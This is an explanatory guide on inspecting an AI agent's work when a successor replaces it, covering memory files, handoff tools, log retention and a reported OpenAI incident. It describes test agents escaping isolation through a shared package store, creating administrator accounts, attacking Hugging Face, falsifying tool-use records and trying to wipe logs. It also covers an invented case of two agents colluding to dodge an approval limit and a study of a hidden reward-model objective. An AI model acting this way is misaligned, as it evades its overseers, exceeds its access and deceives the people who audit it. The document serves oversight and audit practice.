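Memory files can pass on mistakes over a longer period. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that retrieve faulty records as examples, do the next task badly and store the result as a new example. When the researchers added errors to the initial memory of a driving agent, its performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from a further step, in which an old error influences a new general rule that the agent writes. Deleting the original record then no longer removes the error.

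### What agent software passes on today

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets one agent hand a conversation to another, for instance when a customer wants a refund. By default the new agent sees the entire history, which OpenAI's *Handoffs* compares to taking over the conversation. This spares the customer from repeating herself, but it is a poor way to start an inspection, because the new agent may treat its predecessor's actions as its own and judge them as leniently as the models in *Self-Attribution Bias* judged theirs.

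Developers can filter the history a successor receives. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls, the agent's requests to use other software, for example to place an order. The successor can then read what its predecessor wrote but not the record of its actions.

A newer version of OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes an experimental option, off by default, that collapses the earlier transcript into a single summary message. In OpenAI's published code, the function that builds this summary skips items marked as tool approvals, which a successor checking purchases might need. The toolkit can keep a fuller session history separately, where an operator who knows to look can find what the successor did not receive.

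The outgoing agent can also write a short note, such as a reason for the handoff or a summary, which the operator's software can log.

Anthropic's method for long coding projects relies more on written notes. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes an agent that starts each new session with an empty context and learns the state of the work from a progress file and from Git, which records every saved change to a project's files. AI Engineer (2026), reporting a talk on the method, adds that a first agent lists the features to build, with marks for those that pass their tests. The team stored this list in JSON, a structured data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it.

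The progress file is a handover note and has the same weakness as Crundwell's list. The Git history is better evidence because it shows what changed and when, but it covers only the project's files, so it would not show a promise the agent had made to another agent by message.

Neither company designed these handovers to expose anything. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that engineers added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled, then had to reconsider them for Claude Opus 4.5. An operator who relies on such resets for a fresh look at the work could lose that fresh look when a better model no longer needs them.

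### The message board at OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed what one AI agent can inherit from another. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and, as in most of its tests, meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR also counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board between 8 and 13 July.

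The agent that had started the board concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget asked for the first agent's notes and received a file of findings. The new agent read in the notes that its predecessor had already inspected a certain piece of code, so it decided not to check that code itself.

The predecessor also warned that the test's scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Many agents on the board believed this, but according to METR, OpenAI was not using such a check. The successor coordinated hundreds of agents and gave most of its assignments to projects for fooling the nonexistent check. As far as METR's account shows, it never tested the mistaken belief it had inherited.

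### Which records made the board visible

OpenAI had evidence of such boards well before the attack. According to its technical report, a team noticed an agent using one in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the package store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

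On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had disabled the store, responders found an administrator account that the agents had created. They took the store offline and preserved its contents. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the board or see why the agents' messages mattered. People had found the evidence and some had recognised it, but it did not reach someone who would act on it, so the fifth premise failed.

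OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July with an empty store, and by the next day new agents were passing messages again. OpenAI points out that the model behind most of them had been trained while agents were using an earlier board. If the habit of passing messages was in the weights, emptying the store could not remove it.

OpenAI and Hugging Face established the link between their cases by comparing records. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. Three days later, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept with an outside storage company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had found the same storage account. OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at both companies, so they could have altered either set of records, but the match between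 the two would have been hard to fake.

METR later checked the agents' message board against about 1,300 transcripts of their activity. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

Agents falsified records of tool use in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Agents could also edit some logs inside their own workspace, but METR did not rely on those copies. A log is an independent record only if the agent cannot alter the stored copy or the software that writes it.

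The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocuous description. The first reader did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents on the board had approved the submission. METR found no specific sign that either reader was lying. A successor reading its predecessor's transcript could make the same excuse in good faith.

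### What to hand over

The operator should collect the inherited state from the systems that hold it, without relying on the predecessor to supply it.

| Item | Where to get it | Why the successor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions, including accounts the predecessor created | The systems that grant access | An old account can let the predecessor or another agent back in |
| Instructions and every change to them | The operator's version history | They show whether a practice was ever authorised |
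| Action logs | The platform, from copies the agent cannot alter | They show what the agent did, whatever it reported |
| Messages with other agents | The messaging system and, if possible, the other side | A deal may leave no trace except in the conversation that made it |
| Counterparties and standing terms | Contracts and the counterparties themselves | A waiver or discount can continue without any new decision |
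| Open commitments and scheduled jobs | Payment systems, calendars and mail settings | They keep running after the agent stops |
| Memory files with their old versions | Storage that keeps every version | They show when a habit first appeared and how it changed |
| Lists of accounts from outside | Banks, suppliers and cloud providers | They include accounts that the predecessor never mentioned |

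The inventory should start with permissions, because a predecessor with working access is not really absent. OpenAI reports that when it cleaned up after the July incident, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for the board. A list of the accounts that staff had set up would have omitted all 22. The day before the cleanup, agents running on a different model had found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Nobody had given them that material, so the inventory has to cover what earlier agents left behind as well as what the operator deliberately passes on.

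The history of instructions helps the successor judge the predecessor fairly, because an order that breaks today's limit may have been within the limit in January. The history also helps keep the successor from following instructions that no longer apply. *Inherited Goal Drift* tested agents whose instructions were rewritten partway through a run without any announcement. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, apparently guided by their own earlier actions. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched to the new one.

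Each message needs a reliable record of who sent it. On OpenAI's board, any agent could post under any name, and one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but METR found one that seemed to trust a signature without checking it. The agents also used several other channels, so an operator who collects messages only from the official one may miss important messages.

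Requests for the outside lists have to be open-ended, like Swanson's request for all the statements. A company should ask its bank to list every account in the company's name, and its suppliers to list every open order and agreement.

The successor needs to read all this, but it can do so without the power to spend money or change records. Read-only access also limits the damage if the successor shares its predecessor's weakness.

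### Outside records first

The successor should start with outside records, listing what the company owes, owns and has promised according to its banks and suppliers. It should then use the platform's logs to find out how each item came about and who approved it. It should write down what it cannot explain before opening the predecessor's memory files and, last of all, the handover note.

A note read first can steer the successor away from whatever it omits, as Crundwell's list did. It also exposes the successor to its predecessor's view of the job before the successor has formed its own. A successor that reads the note last can treat each sentence as a claim to test. If the note describes all orders as properly approved, the successor can match the orders against the approvals. If the note leaves out an agreement the successor has found, the successor can ask why.

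This order has drawbacks. Outside records arrive slowly and rarely include explanations, so the successor will write down questions that one sentence in the note would have answered. It can cross those out after reading the note, before it reports anything. If the daily work can't wait, the operator can let one agent use the note to handle urgent business while another inspects the records without seeing the note.

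Auditors, by contrast, question the old firm first, but they do so while still deciding whether to accept the client. The experiments on goal drift did not vary the order in which a successor read the records, so the case for starting with outside records is an inference from those experiments and from cases like Dixon.

Having one agent inspect the records and another do the job also makes it easier to decide how much to inherit. The inspecting agent can read all of the predecessor's records, presented as someone else's work. The agent that then does the job starts with a new context containing only the terms and commitments that the inspecting agent has confirmed, so an old habit can reach it only if the inspecting agent let it through.

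### Forty orders of £9,800

An invented example shows what each kind of record adds. A company requires a manager's approval for any order of £10,000 or more. Its purchasing agent, which places about 4,000 orders a year, needs to buy £392,000 of packaging. The supplier's agent proposes splitting the purchase into 40 orders of £9,800, so that no manager has to approve it or ask for competing quotes. The purchasing agent agrees, and three months later the company replaces it.

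| What the successor receives | What it finds there | What it is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The predecessor's summary | 40 packaging orders, all below the approval limit and all delivered | Everything is in order |
| Memory files | Advice to keep this supplier's orders under £10,000 because they go through faster | This is a useful tip |
| Old versions of the memory files | The advice first appeared minutes after a conversation with the supplier's agent | The idea may have come from the supplier |
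| Platform logs | 40 orders of £9,800 placed within an hour, with no request for approval | This may be one purchase split up |
| Logs and the supplier's statement | 40 orders on one side, a single agreement for £392,000 on the other | This was one purchase and needed approval |

Every detail in the summary is accurate, so a successor that only checks it for errors will approve it. The memory file contains a better clue than the summary, but the clue is worded as advice, and a successor that loads the file as its own memory will probably follow it. If the successor reads the same line as evidence, it has a reason to ask who wanted to avoid the limit.

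The logs raise a strong suspicion but don't prove it, because a company with 40 branches might honestly place 40 small orders in an hour. The supplier's statement distinguishes the two cases, since orders from 40 branches would normally go to 40 delivery addresses and would not be part of a single agreement.

The successor has to match each order to the agreement it came from. Comparing totals would not help, since both sides come to £392,000 and no money is missing. The successor also has to group the orders by supplier, because the limit applies to a whole purchase and the software applied it to each order.

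The request for a statement should go to the supplier's accounts department, because the agent that proposed the split could produce 40 matching invoices. If the whole supplier is colluding, the company can still check its own warehouse's delivery records and ask a competitor for a price. If the competitor quotes £350,000 for the same packaging, the missing approval may have cost the company £42,000.

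The transcript of the conversation between the two agents would be the most direct evidence, if anyone has kept it. It would also contain the arguments that persuaded the predecessor, so it is better for the successor to read it after the statement. The successor can report to a manager without the transcript, because the one agreement, the 40 orders and the lack of approval are hard information that the manager can verify in a few minutes.

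### How many messages to read

Reading everything is seldom practical. METR used roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI during six days of work on the July incident. An operator with less to spend can read a random sample.

If a share *p* of the messages contains a trace of a concealed arrangement, a random sample of *n* messages will include at least one trace with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a board with 70,000 messages, the sample needed for a 95 per cent chance is as follows:

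| Share of messages with a trace | Number of such messages | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 70 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 7 | about 24,000 |
| One message only | 1 | 66,500 |

The last two figures are lower than the formula gives because a sample that large covers much of the board. Sampling works well for finding an arrangement that agents discuss often, but it is nearly useless for finding one they settled in a single message.

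The table assumes that the reader recognises every trace. If 1 per cent of messages contain a trace, a reader who misses half the traces has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one in 300 messages, and needs to read about 600 to get back to 95 per cent. The reader's ability to recognise traces matters as much as the sample size, which is a reason to worry about AI readers that adopt the viewpoint of whoever they are reading.

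The operator must also sample the records most likely to contain traces. The board's messages were among 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. Only about 6 per cent were messages, so a random sample of 300 entries would have included about 18. If 1 per cent of messages contained a trace, the chance of finding at least one in that sample would have been 17 per cent.

A random sample is also a poor way to find a pattern. The 40 packaging orders are 1 per cent of the purchasing agent's 4,000, so a sample of 300 would probably include about three, and three orders of £9,800 from a regular supplier would hardly stand out. Sorting all 4,000 by supplier and amount would group the 40 together. The operator should run simple checks on every record first, and use random sampling for problems that a single message can reveal, such as one agent asking another to keep quiet.

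Checking that a record is complete takes fewer messages. If an investigator picks 100 messages at random and finds all of them in the transcripts, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all messages are missing from the transcripts.

### When the arrangement is in the weights

The inventory covers what surrounds the model, such as memory files and contracts. A disposition in the model's weights may leave no trace in these, and finding it requires a different kind of access.

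Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automated graders used in training, including exploiting the graders' known faults. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams that had its weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

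Only one team lacked the training data, so bad luck or a poor choice of tests could explain its failure. The researchers had also planted the objective partly through documents in that data, which gave the other teams something to search for. A disposition that arose by accident might leave no such documents. Still, the result fits the other evidence on handovers. The training data was a record that the model could not alter, and the team without it had to rely on the model's own answers.

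Most companies that use AI agents rent the model from a developer, so they are in the fourth team's position. They can test how a successor responds to the kind of offer its predecessor accepted, but only the developer can search the training data. An operator who finds the same arrangement in successive agents should send the evidence to the developer instead of appointing another copy.

### How long to keep the logs

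An inspection can go back only as far as the logs do. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on personal data, set a different period. This duty was due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

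Even then, the rule would probably not cover the purchasing agent, because the high-risk uses listed in the Act are in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. For most agents, the operator has to choose how long to keep the logs.

Keeping records for six months would often be too short. At Punjab National Bank, the eight guarantees that exposed the Modi arrangement dated from February 2017 and fell due the following January. If the bank had deleted its records after six months, it would have lost them by mid-August, five months before the firms asked for new guarantees. The foreign banks would still have had their copies, but the successor would have had none of the bank's own records to compare with them.

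A better rule is for the operator to keep the logs that explain a contract until the contract has ended and a successor has had time to inspect it. If the company replaces its agent once a year, it needs to keep logs for at least a year plus the time the inspection takes, or each successor will find some records of its predecessor's work already missing.

Keeping everything that long may be expensive, and the logs may contain personal data that the company has no right to store indefinitely. Records of orders, approvals, permission changes and messages with outsiders take up little space and provide most of the information needed for a reconciliation. The operator can keep these for years and delete the bulky transcripts sooner, except any that relate to an open question.

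Logs can also disappear long before any deadline. Most of the transcripts METR examined lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because workspace resets had erased it. Some agents had tried to trigger resets to wipe their recent records, though METR saw no sign that they succeeded. The platform should therefore copy each log entry, as the agent acts, to separate storage where neither the predecessor nor the successor can delete it.
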